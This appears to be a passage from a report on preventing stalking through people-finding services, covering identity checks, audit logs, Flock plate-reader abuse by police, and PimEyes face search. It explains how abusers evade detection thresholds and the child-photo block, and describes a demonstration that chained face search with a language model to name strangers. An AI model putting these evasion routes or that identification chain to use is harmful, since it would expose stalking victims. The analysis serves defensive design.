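For an abuse survivor, the risk of an identity check may outweigh the benefit of the service. A breach at the verification company could expose the new address on her licence to anyone willing to pay. She may also have trouble passing the check if she left home without her documents or recently changed her name. NIST allows for this by having trained staff handle exceptions and by letting other people vouch for the applicant. A shelter worker could vouch for her.

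One remedy is for a people-finding provider to delete the document scan and face data the same day. It could keep the user's name and the result of the check, so that it could still report the user to the police. NIST's standard requires identity services to have a policy for keeping, protecting and deleting personal data, including what happens if the company closes or merges.

Prompt deletion would protect everyone whose check took place before a break-in, but thieves already inside the system could still take each new scan before the company deleted it. The people selling the licences claimed to have been copying new data for more than a year, and their total grew by nearly 400,000 in 24 hours.

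It would be safer not to collect the scan at all. NIST also accepts digital evidence, such as a mobile driving licence or a statement that the issuer has signed electronically. The provider can check the signature without storing a picture of a card. Iain Corby, speaking for a group of age verification companies, made the general case in a comment under the USinfoSearch article, writing that "the only non-hackable database is no database at all". His group wants people to be able to prove their age without disclosing who they are.

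The same approach could work for professions. A licensing board could issue a credential showing only that its holder is a licensed process server and that the licence is valid until June. The people-finding service would not store the holder's name, face or address, so thieves who broke in could not steal them, but the service also could not give the holder's name to the police.

As a compromise, the licensing board could keep each user's name while the provider sees only a code that stays the same for that user. The provider could then enforce daily limits and ban users, and a court could order the board to reveal a user's name. This would work for process servers and lawyers, who already have a licensing body. Fraud victims and tenants don't have one, so they would first have to find someone willing to hold their names.

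## Audit logs and the review of searches

A provider depends on its audit log to find out what users do once they have access. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Flock, an American company whose roadside cameras photograph passing cars so that police can search for them by licence plate. Police agencies choose which officers get a login, and the system records every search. Some officers still tracked former partners for months, apparently because few agencies read the records.

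### What a log should record

A Flock search is easy to record because the officer types in a plate and a reason and gets back a list of sightings. But an AI agent may send dozens of queries for a single request and open many pages that it never mentions. If a process server asks an agent for a defendant's address, a useful log entry would have at least six fields.

| Field | What it contains | What a reviewer can check |
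|---|---|---|
| User | Account, device, employer and any client | Whether the account's owner ran the search |
| Target | The name or photo supplied, and the person the agent settled on | Whether the user keeps looking for the same person |
| Stated reason | Purpose and case number | Whether the target is a party to the case |
| Queries | Everything the agent and its sub-agents searched for | Whether the agent also looked up the defendant's sister |
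| Pages retrieved | Each page and when the agent opened it | What the user may have seen besides the answer |
| Answer | The text and any files the user received | How much the provider disclosed |

The user field needs more than a login name. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from the civil liberties law firm Institute for Justice, lists incidents involving automated licence plate readers. One involves an Indianapolis officer charged with tracking his ex-wife. He allegedly ran more than 1,000 searches with a colleague's credentials, so the login alone would have pointed to the colleague. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes a former sheriff's office employee in Georgia who allegedly used the office's system more than 60 times in the three weeks after leaving. Comparing the log with the payroll would have exposed that account.

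The target field is harder to fill in for an agent's search than for a Flock search. When a user pastes in anonymous forum posts, there is no name to record until the agent finds one, so the software has to complete the entry at the end of the run. Otherwise, a stalker who submits a photo on Monday, a username on Tuesday and a phone number on Wednesday will seem to be looking for three different people. The log also has to include the pages the agent retrieved, because the agent can find a name without giving it in its answer.

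### Who can read it, and for how long

Thieves would want a log like this because it would hold people's addresses along with the names of those looking for them. The provider could reduce the risk by replacing the name of each person searched for with a code that its software computes from the person's identity and a secret key. The same person would always get the same code, so a reviewer could see that one account had searched for the same person eleven times and ask for permission to see the name. The key is needed because a thief could otherwise compute the codes for everyone in a phone book and compare them with the log.

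People who review the logs also need supervision. In Milwaukee, an internal affairs detective was investigating another officer's misuse of Flock when a separate inquiry found that the detective had allegedly misused it too. In some towns the police chief administers the agency's Flock account, and some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over misuse. At least one person who reads the log should therefore be outside the user's chain of command, and the system should record every time a reviewer opens an entry.

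The log has to last long enough for someone to complain. The Milwaukee officer under investigation ran his searches in spring 2025, but the department didn't open its case until December. In Chatham County, Georgia, an officer resigned in August 2026 after questions about searches from late 2024 and early 2025. If the agencies had deleted their logs after 30 days, they would have lost the evidence in both cases. One compromise would be to delete the retrieved pages and answers after 90 days but keep the user, target code, time and reason for two years or more.

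The provider can make tampering visible by chaining the log entries together. Its software computes a short digital fingerprint from each entry and the fingerprint before it. If someone later changes or removes an entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. The provider also has to send the newest fingerprint to an outside party every day, because an employee with enough access could otherwise recompute the whole chain. Chaining can't reveal a search that the system never recorded, or show that a user gave a false reason for a search.

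Carelessness can damage audits as much as tampering can. *APD License Plate Reader* (2025), by the Office of the City Auditor in Austin, Texas, found that missing or late data had caused problems in the police's regular audits of plate searches. It recommended automating data collection and setting a written timeline for reporting the results.

### Promises to keep nothing

Several AI companies offer business customers contracts under which they don't store prompts or answers after replying. A newspaper or law firm has good reason to want this, since its prompts can reveal sources or clients. But a provider that keeps nothing can't notice that one of the newspaper's employees looks up the same woman every week. It can still run a classifier on each request before deleting it, but the classifier helps only if the request looks suspicious by itself.

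The provider could exclude people-finding from these contracts. The newspaper would then have to choose between the search tool and its sources' confidentiality. Or the customer could store the log on its own servers, while the provider kept only the fingerprints that show whether anyone has altered it. That would protect the sources but leave the customer to review its own staff's searches, as police agencies do with Flock.

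As a compromise, the provider could log the user, target code, time and type of purpose, and the customer could keep everything else in case a court or an outside auditor asks for it. The provider could then count repeated searches without reading the newspaper's prompts. However, it could no longer tell these customers that it keeps nothing, and a court could order it to hand over the codes and the key.

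### Flock's searches before anyone checked

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* carries an August 2026 Washington Post analysis of police and court records. It found that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers over unauthorised use of plate readers. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock. In 26 of the 50, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

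One of the accused was Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia. He had searched for the cars of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times. Before Bakely learned how he always knew where she was, she had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. State agents arrested Steffman in November 2025, and he died before trial.

The 46 cases amount to about one in 3,000 of Flock's roughly 140,000 active users. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a Flock investor, compared the cases with the hundreds of thousands of officers nationwide and called the number "infinitesimally small". But the 46 are only the officers who were caught and then publicly accused by authorities, and the remaining users include everyone whose searches nobody has checked. The cases also go back several years, while the user count is current.

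The number of known cases rose quickly as more people looked for them. Within about a week, the Post had confirmed more than a dozen others. By early September, FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse* (2026) reported just under 50 known incidents in Georgia alone. The 46 is therefore a minimum. To estimate the real rate, auditors would have to draw a random sample of users from many agencies and compare their searches with case files.

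Reviewers could learn little from the reasons given for searches. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and less than 3% were linked to a criminal case.

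Vague entries like these don't show that the searches were improper, since honest detectives in a hurry also type "inv", but they make improper searches harder to spot. Kilmer (2026) reports in *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* that the officer entered "investigation" as the reason for all his searches. A people-finding service that accepted any text as a reason would probably end up with a similar log, where most searches were explained as "legal" or "work".

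### What changed when agencies read the logs

In April 2026 Flock launched an optional tool called Audit Assistance. According to Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026), it looks for search patterns outside an agency's typical usage, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night. Kantra (2026), writing for the consumer technology site Techlicious, adds that the tool can flag an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers. A supervisor then reviews the flagged searches.

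Firings and arrests followed, many of them in Georgia. Albany's police department fired five officers in July after the tool, according to Flock, flagged signs of misconduct. Savannah fired six employees, and the mayor said the software had identified the potential misuse. Bibb County's sheriff credited the tool with uncovering three former deputies accused of tracking people they had relationships with. Both the company and the agencies had an interest in saying that the safeguards worked.

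Press coverage and public pressure were growing at the same time. Georgia authorities had charged Steffman and a sheriff's office secretary before the tool's general release, and residents were protesting against Flock at council meetings. *Amid growing scrutiny, Atlanta police look to root out Flock misuse* (Abusaid, 2026) describes the city's audit as another response to the growing number of firings and arrests. Gwinnett County police arrested one officer in May, a month before the department gained access to Flock's new auditing system, and charged two more in September.

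The tool probably made the logs easy to review, while public pressure made police chiefs want to review them. The tool was available nationwide, so the concentration of cases in Georgia suggests that local circumstances also mattered. Flock is based there, local reporters covered the story closely, and misusing a plate reader is a specific crime under state law. A fair test would compare similar agencies with and without the tool over the same months. Even then, chiefs who chose to turn it on may also have been more willing to fire people.

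Atlanta's audit is the largest with published totals. *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that a month-long review covered 115,578 searches from 2026 and flagged about 79, or 0.07%, for further investigation. The police chief expected that investigation to take up to 60 days. On 18 November, *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (95.5 WSB, 2026) gave the same totals and again reported that an answer was expected within 60 days.

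Atlanta police said that the other 99.93% of searches were within policy and training. A month seems too short to establish that. Comparing every search with a case file, at five minutes each, would take about 9,600 hours, or a month's work for about 60 people. More likely, the reviewers found nothing suspicious about those searches in the log. If an officer had searched for an ex-wife once and typed a plausible reason, that search would be counted in the 99.93%.

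A smaller audit in Hall County, Georgia, gave very different results. Reviewers flagged 85 of the 758 searches they examined, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Another Hall County sheriff’s deputy resigns over Flock access; 7 cases total*. Seven employees were fired or resigned. According to the sheriff's statement, carried by WSB-TV (2026), the review was based on an audit and irregularities that Flock had supplied, so the 758 searches were probably already suspicious. In CBS News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired*, the sheriff blamed both the police profession and Flock for the lack of safeguards.

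In McDonough, also in Georgia, police reviewed 32 flagged searches and decided that all were legitimate. FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals* notes that the police did not explain why the searches had been flagged. Only someone with access to the case files could tell whether the flags were all false alarms or the department was too easy on its own officers.

### Who noticed the misuse

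Most entries in the Institute for Justice database don't identify who discovered the misuse. Among the rest, an audit uncovered it in at least a dozen, a reporter or news outlet in at least ten, and a complaint from the person being tracked or someone close to the case in at least six. These are rough counts of publicised cases, and cases that reporters uncover are more likely to be publicised. They still show that agencies often learned of misuse by their own officers from outsiders.

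| Who noticed | Case | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | A Little Rock officer searched for an ex-girlfriend 28 times in 10 days | An audit of the department's searches |
| A target | A Milwaukee officer allegedly ran 179 searches for two people | A public website with police search logs |
| Reporters | A Florida deputy allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date | Unusual patterns in his department's audit data |
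| Colleagues | A Virginia investigator faced charges over her use of Flock | Other employees reported their concerns |

The website in the Milwaukee case, Have I Been Flocked, collects police search logs released through public records requests and lets people look up their own plates. One of the two people found that the officer, Josue Ayala, had searched their plate 55 times, and filed a complaint. Investigators then found that he had searched the other person's plate 124 times. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an officer's abuse learned from the site that he had allegedly been searching for her.

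Flock has since made such discoveries harder. Its "network audit logs" let agencies that share camera data see one another's searches. Kilmer reports that, according to a January 2026 company statement, Flock began removing identifying information from these logs, so they no longer show which officer searched or for which plate. According to van Pelt's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, a post on Have I Been Flocked, the company argues that the details would endanger "officer safety". Tyson (2026), in Tom's Hardware, cites a 404 Media report that Flock repeatedly tried to get Have I Been Flocked taken down.

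Van Pelt objects that the change stops both stalking victims and other police departments from spotting suspicious searches. That is a serious loss, because outsiders found many of the cases. But a public log is also dangerous. A drug dealer could look up his own plate to learn whether police were watching him, and a searchable log of people-finding requests would reveal which reporters were investigating whom.

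A people-finding provider could let people check only their own names, after proving who they are and after a delay that protects open investigations. The woman in Stow would still learn that someone was looking for her. But she would first have to know that the service existed and trust it with her new identity.

### Case numbers and the controls of August 2026

On 13 August 2026, about a week after the Post's report, Flock's chief executive announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) that the company would make several optional controls compulsory by the end of the year. Police would need a case code for every search except in emergencies, and Flock would flag each emergency search for review. Every police customer would also have to use Audit Assistance, which about a third had already adopted.

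Flock also plans to lock users out automatically when their searches meet its criteria for abnormal behaviour, until an administrator has reviewed the account. Fortune (2026) describes the lockout as part of the compulsory audit tool, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) reported that the company was still considering it.

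Flock had let agencies require case numbers since July 2025. Its chief executive said the company had hoped that local lawmakers would make the optional controls mandatory. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the change but saw no reason why Flock hadn't designed the system that way from the start.

A case number makes a false reason for a search easier to detect, but only if someone compares the search with the case. In 2023, a police officer in Evansville, Indiana, entered the number of a real incident to disguise searches on the face search tool Clearview AI for people who had nothing to do with it (Smalley, *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons*). Software that only checked whether the case existed would have accepted his searches.

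The Evansville department caught the officer because he ran far more searches than his work output could explain. His pictures were also unusual because most came from social media, whereas investigators usually search for faces from security cameras. According to American City & County's *Evansville police to add safeguards after officer’s ‘misuse’ of AI software*, he ran the searches from April to December 2023, and the department found them in March 2024 while preparing to renew its contract with Clearview. The chief then ordered quarterly audits. The officer served a 21-day unpaid suspension and resigned.

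Langley's announcement mentions no check that a plate belongs to the case an officer enters, and leaves that work to the agencies. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* points out that customers will have to enforce many of the new features themselves. The Institute for Justice (2026) called the changes "window dressing", arguing from its experience in Norfolk that audits can't work when the people responsible for them are understaffed.

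Flock also cut its default storage period for plate data from 30 days to seven, although existing customers keep their current periods. The shorter default limits how far back an officer can trace a car, but doesn't affect how long an agency keeps its search logs. A people-finding service should also set the two periods separately, so that it can delete old location data to protect the people being searched for without deleting records that could reveal abuse. A provider whose agent searches the open web can't limit how long the location data is stored, because other people run the websites.

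### A simple rule for spotting abuse

Flock doesn't publish its criteria for abnormal searches, arguing that this would help people avoid detection. But the basic idea is easy to reproduce. The reviewer counts how often each user has searched for each target in the past 30 days and compares the result with what is normal for users doing similar work:

flag the user if n > m + 3s

Here n is the number of times the user searched for one target, m is the average number of searches per target among the user's peers, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the peers' searches per target vary. If detectives search for each plate four times a month on average, with a standard deviation of three, the rule flags anyone who searches for one plate more than 13 times in a month.

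Applied to some of the known cases, this invented threshold would work well for the obsessive searchers and badly for the rest.

| Case | Searches | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 in 10 days | Yes |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 124 and 55 in about two months | Yes, for both plates |
| Sharonville, Ohio | 29 over several months | Probably not |
| Menasha, Wisconsin | 5 | No |

The Menasha case shows that a few searches can do a lot of harm. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that the officer, who has pleaded not guilty, is accused of only five unauthorised searches. He allegedly used Flock to check whether the woman he was seeing had visited an abortion clinic, and labelled the searches as "welfare" checks. A search-count threshold low enough to flag him would also flag many detectives looking for a stolen car.

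Reviewers can combine the count with other signs. Van Pelt found that Steffman had run 2,707 searches for only 42 plates, giving four reasons, and that 411 of the searches were for a single plate. About 20% of those 411 fell outside his usual hours. None of this proves stalking, as van Pelt acknowledges, but it would justify asking the chief for a case file.

The choice of peers also matters, because if half an agency's officers look up their friends, those searches will seem normal there. An officer fired in Niceville, Florida, told the Post that pretty much everybody in his department misused the system, though his chief said an audit had found only one offender. In Braselton's records, another officer's searches looked even more suspicious to van Pelt than Steffman's. A people-finding provider should therefore compare a process server's searches with those of process servers everywhere,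 not just those at the same firm.

The rule's biggest weakness for people-finding is that it depends on repeated searches. An officer who wants to follow someone's car has to keep searching because the car moves, but a home address usually stays the same, so a stalker may need only one search. Flock's success in catching people who ran hundreds of searches is therefore weak evidence of how many one-time address lookups a log review would catch.

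Random checks can reach single searches, but only a few of them. If a reviewer examines a share r of all searches, chosen at random, and recognises every abusive one, the chance of catching a user who makes k abusive searches is:

1 − (1 − r)^k

If reviewers check a random 2% of searches, the chance that they check at least one abusive search is about 97% for someone who made 179, like the Milwaukee officer, about 10% for someone who made five, and 2% for someone who made one. Checking half of all searches would raise the chance of catching a single abusive search to 50%, but it would take 25 times as many checks, and most would happen after the user had the address.

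A provider could review searches more selectively, checking every search for a home address but few for a company's phone number. It could also compare the target with the parties named in the court case. A further option is to hold back an answer when public records show that the user and target once lived together. This would catch some former partners, but it would also catch people looking for a missing brother and miss a stalker who had never lived with the target.

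### Deterrence and late detection

Langley told the Post that misuse of Flock was inevitable and that the company could make sure officers knew they would be held accountable. That could discourage abuse if officers believed it, but many evidently didn't. They had to log in and were supposed to enter a reason for each search, so they should have known that the system kept records, but they still ran hundreds of searches. The Niceville officer thought his department didn't audit nearly enough.

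The publicity of 2026 didn't stop everyone either. According to the Institute for Justice, a former Indiana deputy allegedly looked up his ex-girlfriend's plate more than 2,000 times between January and August of that year. The audit tool launched during those months, and many of the arrests in Georgia took place then too. Databases of abuse can't show how many officers stopped misusing searches because they feared an audit. A better measure of deterrence would be whether repeated searches for the same plate fell after an agency announced monthly reviews.

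Penalties vary widely, which may weaken the deterrent. A California deputy who used Flock as part of a wider stalking campaign received six years in prison. A Florida officer who tracked his girlfriend got five years' probation and a $618 fine. An Idaho sheriff kept searching for his wife's car several times a day after a prosecutor filed a complaint about him. The attorney general brought no charges, partly because misusing a plate reader is not a separate crime in the state. Some stalkers don't fear punishment at all, as the murder of Amy Boyer showed.

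Detecting misuse late can still protect the target when the abuse depends on repeated searches. An automatic lockout after the fourteenth search would have prevented almost all of Steffman's 411 searches for one plate, but it would not protect a survivor whose address the first search had revealed.

For that situation, a second person has to approve the search before the answer goes out. In Gwinnett County, officers now submit a request and a justification to a supervisor, who decides whether the search is needed and runs it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, goes further in *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), which argues that police should need a judge's warrant to search past plate data for a specific vehicle. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, warned that waiting for a warrant could delay the response to an active threat.

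A people-finding provider could require human approval only for home addresses and other answers that it can't take back. A bank or newspaper could assign a manager to approve such requests, and an emergency exception could cover missing children. For freelance reporters and fraud victims, the provider would have to employ someone to decide, and that person might know little about the requester's purpose beyond what the requester had typed.

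## What face search engines show

Police officers get their Flock logins from an employer, but anyone with a photo can use PimEyes, a search engine for faces. Its owner has tried to prevent misuse through written rules, payment, blocks and bans, without checking who the users are. Journalists and prosecutors have tested several of these controls from outside, and the results show how well they prevent misuse without identity checks.

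### From a face to a link

A face search engine builds its index before anyone searches. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads pictures from the web. Other software finds the faces in them and turns each one into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that Lermen and colleagues used to compare profiles of forum users. Two photos of one person should produce similar lists, even if taken ten years apart. The company stores each list in the index with the address of the page where the photo appeared.

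When a user uploads a photo, the software converts that face too and looks for the closest lists in the index. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. Two photos of the same face should score close to 1. The engine returns the photos that score above a cut-off, with links to the pages they came from.

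A large index produces many false matches unless the cut-off for a match is very strict. If the software confused two strangers once in a million comparisons, a single search of 10 billion faces would return about 10,000 photos of the wrong people. PimEyes' home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, advertises more than 10 billion images. It lists the accuracy as 99.5% in one place and 98% in another, without defining either figure.

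Outside tests suggest that the engine works well but makes mistakes. According to CPO Magazine's *PimEyes Face Search Engine Alarmingly Thorough and Accurate*, the New York Times tried it on its own reporters in 2022 and it found decades-old pictures, partly hidden faces and faces in blurry crowds. One set of results in Allyn's *'Too dangerous'* (2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, included people who had nothing to do with the search.

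In practice, a face search of the web needs an index. *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), an analysis by the research service of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), considers whether police could search without one. Software can compare two photos directly, but crawling the whole web afresh for each search would take months or years. Ordinary image search engines can't replace an index, because they match captions or superficial likeness and rarely include the right face among the candidates.

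Only a few companies hold large face indexes, so an AI agent with a normal search tool can't easily do face search by itself. A regulator could target those companies, which in principle makes face search easier to control than searches of forum posts.

### The self-search rule

Two Polish programmers founded PimEyes in 2017, and Giorgi Gobronidze, an academic in Georgia, acquired it in 2021. The company presents it as a way for people to find where their own pictures appear. Its terms, as quoted in a 2025 letter from a US senator, state that "any search pertaining to other individuals is strictly prohibited". Gobronidze has said that users may also search for people who consent.

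To search PimEyes, a user uploads a photo and ticks a few boxes. ABC 17 News' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*, a CNN Business report, found no mechanism to make people search only for their own faces. Several Twitter users said they had used the site to try to identify people who stormed the US Capitol. PimEyes said it knew about this but couldn't prevent it, because it can't verify who is searching.

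PimEyes could check whether users are searching for themselves more easily than most people-finding services could. In Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ‘ethical use’ of facial recognition search site*, John Gunn, whose company sells biometric identification, suggests that PimEyes ask for photo ID, have a verification company check it, and then use its own face matching to limit the search. An identity check normally doesn't reveal a user's purpose, but here it could, because a match between the user's live face and the uploaded photo would show that they are searching for themselves.

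Such a check would require honest users to submit a passport and a face scan, and it would end some searches that many people would defend. Biometric Update's *Police set facial recognition on collision course with AI Act in Germany* reports that journalists used PimEyes to find Daniela Klette, a fugitive accused of belonging to the Red Army Faction, a German terrorist group. Police later arrested her in Berlin.

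PimEyes also has a commercial reason not to enforce the rule. It advertises "enterprise-grade" search on its home page to lawyers, private investigators and security teams, who are mostly paid to investigate other people.

The rule came under political pressure in 2025, after the activist Dominick Skinner and others used PimEyes to identify officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), many of whom wear masks on duty. Skinner says 35% of a face is enough to identify someone. Senator Blackburn (2025) cited reporting that the group had identified at least 20 officers in a letter to Gobronidze. Politico reported that the wider campaign, called the ICE List, had published the names of more than 100 ICE employees. ICE did not comment on whether Skinner's identifications were correct.

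Blackburn argued that gangs could use the site to target officers and their relatives. The ICE List doesn't publish addresses, but Skinner acknowledged that a name is enough to find personal information online. Others would see naming a masked officer as a way to hold the government to account. PimEyes's terms forbid the search for either purpose, but its software allowed it. The letter asked what the company does to enforce its terms. It also asked how PimEyes checks that people search for themselves when it demands proof of identity only from those who want to be left out of the results.

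### What payment buys

Anyone can run a basic search for free. Subscribers also see where the photos came from, which is what a stalker needs. In Germany the cheapest plan costs €32.90 a month, according to *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026), an article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org. A subscriber who used the full allowance would pay about 1.5 cents a search.

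| Plan | Searches a day | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Plus | 75 | 10 |
| PROtect | 125 | 20 |
| Advanced | Unlimited | 500 |

An alert notifies the subscriber when a new photo of a chosen face appears online. Someone monitoring their own face may need a few alerts, based on different photos, but it's hard to see why they would need 500. Blackburn pointed out that a stalker could use alerts to receive each new picture of a target automatically.

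Payment can deter misuse a little if it leaves a name that the police can trace. But a card payment doesn't show whose face the customer will search for, and it didn't deter Amy Boyer's killer, who paid by credit card. PimEyes also lets subscribers skip CAPTCHAs, so they can use simple software to search faster.

### Monitoring and bans

PimEyes said in 2022 that a data security unit looks for suspicious activity, such as a man who searches only for women or a user who uploads a photo of a child (Malwarebytes, *Face search engine PimEyes accused of “surveillance and stalking on a scale”*, 2022). A check for the first pattern would miss a man who looks for one former partner and then closes his account.

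Gobronidze told NPR in 2023 that PimEyes' detection tools had intercepted a few hundred cases of misuse, such as stalking or searching for children. He took this as a sign that critics overstate the problem. Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children's faces* (2023) reported that the company had banned over 200 accounts for inappropriate searches of children's faces, and that the site handled about 118,000 searches a day.

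At that rate, 300 searches take less than four minutes. So either almost everyone was searching for themselves, or the tools missed nearly all the misuse. The number of interceptions can't show which, just as Flock's 46 known cases don't show how many officers misused its cameras. The low figure is hard to believe, because PimEyes's terms count every search for another person as a violation. The figures for interceptions and bans also come from the company itself. An outside auditor could test them by taking a random sample of accounts and checking how many different people each had searched for.

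That audit may no longer be possible, because PimEyes now promises to discard searches once it has returned the results and never to store uploaded photos. This promise seems hard to reconcile with its alerts, since the company has to keep at least a numerical representation of a face to watch for it.

### Children's faces

In October 2023 PimEyes began blocking searches for children. Gobronidze said he had planned this since he acquired the site, but the block was fully in place only after the New York Times published an article on AI-based threats to children.

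Software estimates the age of the face in the uploaded photo and refuses the search if the person seems to be a minor. Unlike the self-search rule, the block doesn't depend on the user's honesty. Gobronidze said it worked well for children under 14 but had "accuracy issues" with teenagers. Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches of Children's Faces* reports that the Times tested it with a photo of the actors Mary-Kate and Ashley Olsen as children. The software blocked the search for the twin facing the camera but allowed the search for the twin in profile.

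One photo isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows an easy way around the block. A stalker with several pictures of a 15-year-old can try them in turn until the software classifies one as an adult. A stricter setting would block more photos of teenagers, but also more photos of adults who look young. PimEyes could let those adults prove their age, but that would require the identity check it has avoided.

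The block applies to the photo a user uploads, so it doesn't by itself remove pictures of children from the index. Pieter Arntz, who wrote both Malwarebytes articles, uploaded a 20-year-old picture of himself and got back a current one. Uploading a current photo of an adult could presumably turn up childhood pictures in the same way.

The restriction also affected honest users, including parents who had used the site to find pictures of their children that they didn't know were online. PimEyes made an exception for human rights organisations that work on children's rights, which amounts to a small access tier. It excludes parents, although they could show a birth certificate.

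### Opting out

People can ask PimEyes to leave them out of its results. Cher Scarlett, a computer engineer, tried this in 2022, after a search for her own face turned up images of her sexual exploitation years earlier. She first paid for a plan that includes help with removing photos from other websites, but the images kept appearing. The plans cost between $90 and $300 a month, which she called "extortion".

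She then used the free opt-out, and in April PimEyes told her it had removed the potential results containing her face. When the New York Times searched for her some weeks later, it got about 100 results, including some of the images she most wanted gone.

Gobronidze explained that an opt-out blocks photos that are very similar to the one submitted, and the company advises people to send several requests with different photos. In terms of the formula above, the opt-out removes every photo that scores above some cut-off against the submitted one. A photo from another decade, or one taken from the side, may score too low against the submitted photo to be removed, but high enough against a stalker's picture to appear in the results. PimEyes could lower the cut-off, but that would also hide photos of other people who look similar. Allyn reported in 2023 that tests still showed the opt-out didn't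 always work.

It also requires more proof than a search does. The Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert*, from the prosecutor's office for Chicago and its suburbs, found that the company's instructions contradicted each other. One page said the name must stay visible on people's ID copies, while the privacy policy said to cover everything except the photo. The prosecutors advised people to hide their names. They had not determined whether the contradiction was an oversight or deception.

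Requiring some proof before removal makes sense, because otherwise a fraudster who uses stolen photos could remove the victim's face and make the fraud harder to discover. But a live face check would prove the same thing without giving PimEyes a name. An abuse survivor who sends an uncovered licence gives the company her name and, if she follows the instructions badly, her new address.

### Illinois and the blocked countries

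Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets residents sue companies that mishandle their biometric data. In its privacy policy of 4 April 2023, PimEyes said it offered no services in Illinois or to Illinois residents, and claimed to have taken all possible technical measures to block data that could reasonably be linked to those residents.

Later that month, the Cook County prosecutors opened the site on a computer and a phone in Illinois, searched for three local public figures and one private citizen, and found photos of all four. The test was small, and three of the four people were easy to find, but it disproved both claims.

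Excluding the residents' faces is difficult, since a photo doesn't show where the person lives. It is easier to block visitors from Illinois, because a website can estimate a visitor's location from their internet connection. Visitors can disguise their location, but the prosecutors apparently didn't need to.

Gobronidze also told NPR that PimEyes blocks access in 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, because their governments could use it against protesters. His statement is the only evidence for this, and a government agency is better able than most users to get around such a block by connecting through another country.

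### "We don't identify people"

Gobronidze's main defence is that the site gives out links, not names. "We don't identify people," he told Allyn. "We identify websites that identify images similar to the search material." He adds that the service has legitimate uses, such as exposing scams and identity theft, and that people "are not as terrible as sometimes we like to imagine". Netzpolitik.org used a similar argument, that the stalker is the human and not the search engine, as the headline of a 2022 article about him.

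Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group that complained to the UK's data regulator in 2022, replies that the links are the danger, because a photo on a company's website shows where someone works and the text of a blog post may give away the area where they live. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objects that people can't opt out of having a face. The club's *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026) warns that anyone who moves around in public becomes recognisable to any third party.

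In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how easily the links from a face search can lead to a person's name. Their system, I-XRAY, picked out the faces of passers-by in video from Meta's smart glasses and sent each face to PimEyes. A language model then identified the person from the linked pages. The system looked the name up on a people-search site, which could supply a home address and phone number. The students filmed themselves greeting strangers as if they had met before.

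Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release their code, but they published instructions for opting out of the services they had used. Their video shows that the chain works but doesn't measure how often. It still undermines the defence that PimEyes doesn't identify people, since a program can now complete the identification while the stranger is still in view.

The students' project also shows why a control at one company may fail. PimEyes received a photo, the language model received web pages and a request to extract a name, and the people-search site received the name. Only the students' software handled every step. The model's provider would have had little reason to refuse, because people often ask chatbots to pull names out of web pages. PimEyes had the clearest warning, a stream of different faces from one account, and it could have stopped the search by checking that the face belonged to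 the user.

Gobronidze is right that many searches are harmless, but some of them don't require a service that lets anyone look up a stranger. Someone who suspects that a date's photos are stolen can find out in seconds, and this needs only a comparison with known photos. Scarlett would not have known about the images of herself without PimEyes, but finding them took only a search for her own face.

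### Nine million photos without a password

A people-finding service can also expose people by storing what its users upload. ClarityCheck invites users to "identify anyone in a photo", though it denies using facial recognition. In 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found more than 9 million of its image files, about 450 gigabytes, in online storage that anyone could open without logging in. Arntz (2026) describes the case in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*.

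ClarityCheck disputed that the files were publicly exposed, arguing that a visitor needed an address that search engines didn't list. But Fowler had found the addresses in the code of the company's website. Although he had alerted ClarityCheck earlier, it didn't restrict access until the magazine WIRED contacted it in July. Bada (2026) notes in *9 millions de photos exposées* that the service had promised "private and secure" searches.

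ClarityCheck requires users to tick a box confirming that they own the photo, appear in it or have permission to upload it, but as Arntz points out, this can't stop anyone from lying. If the exposed files were photos users had uploaded to search, many of them probably showed people who had never heard of the company.

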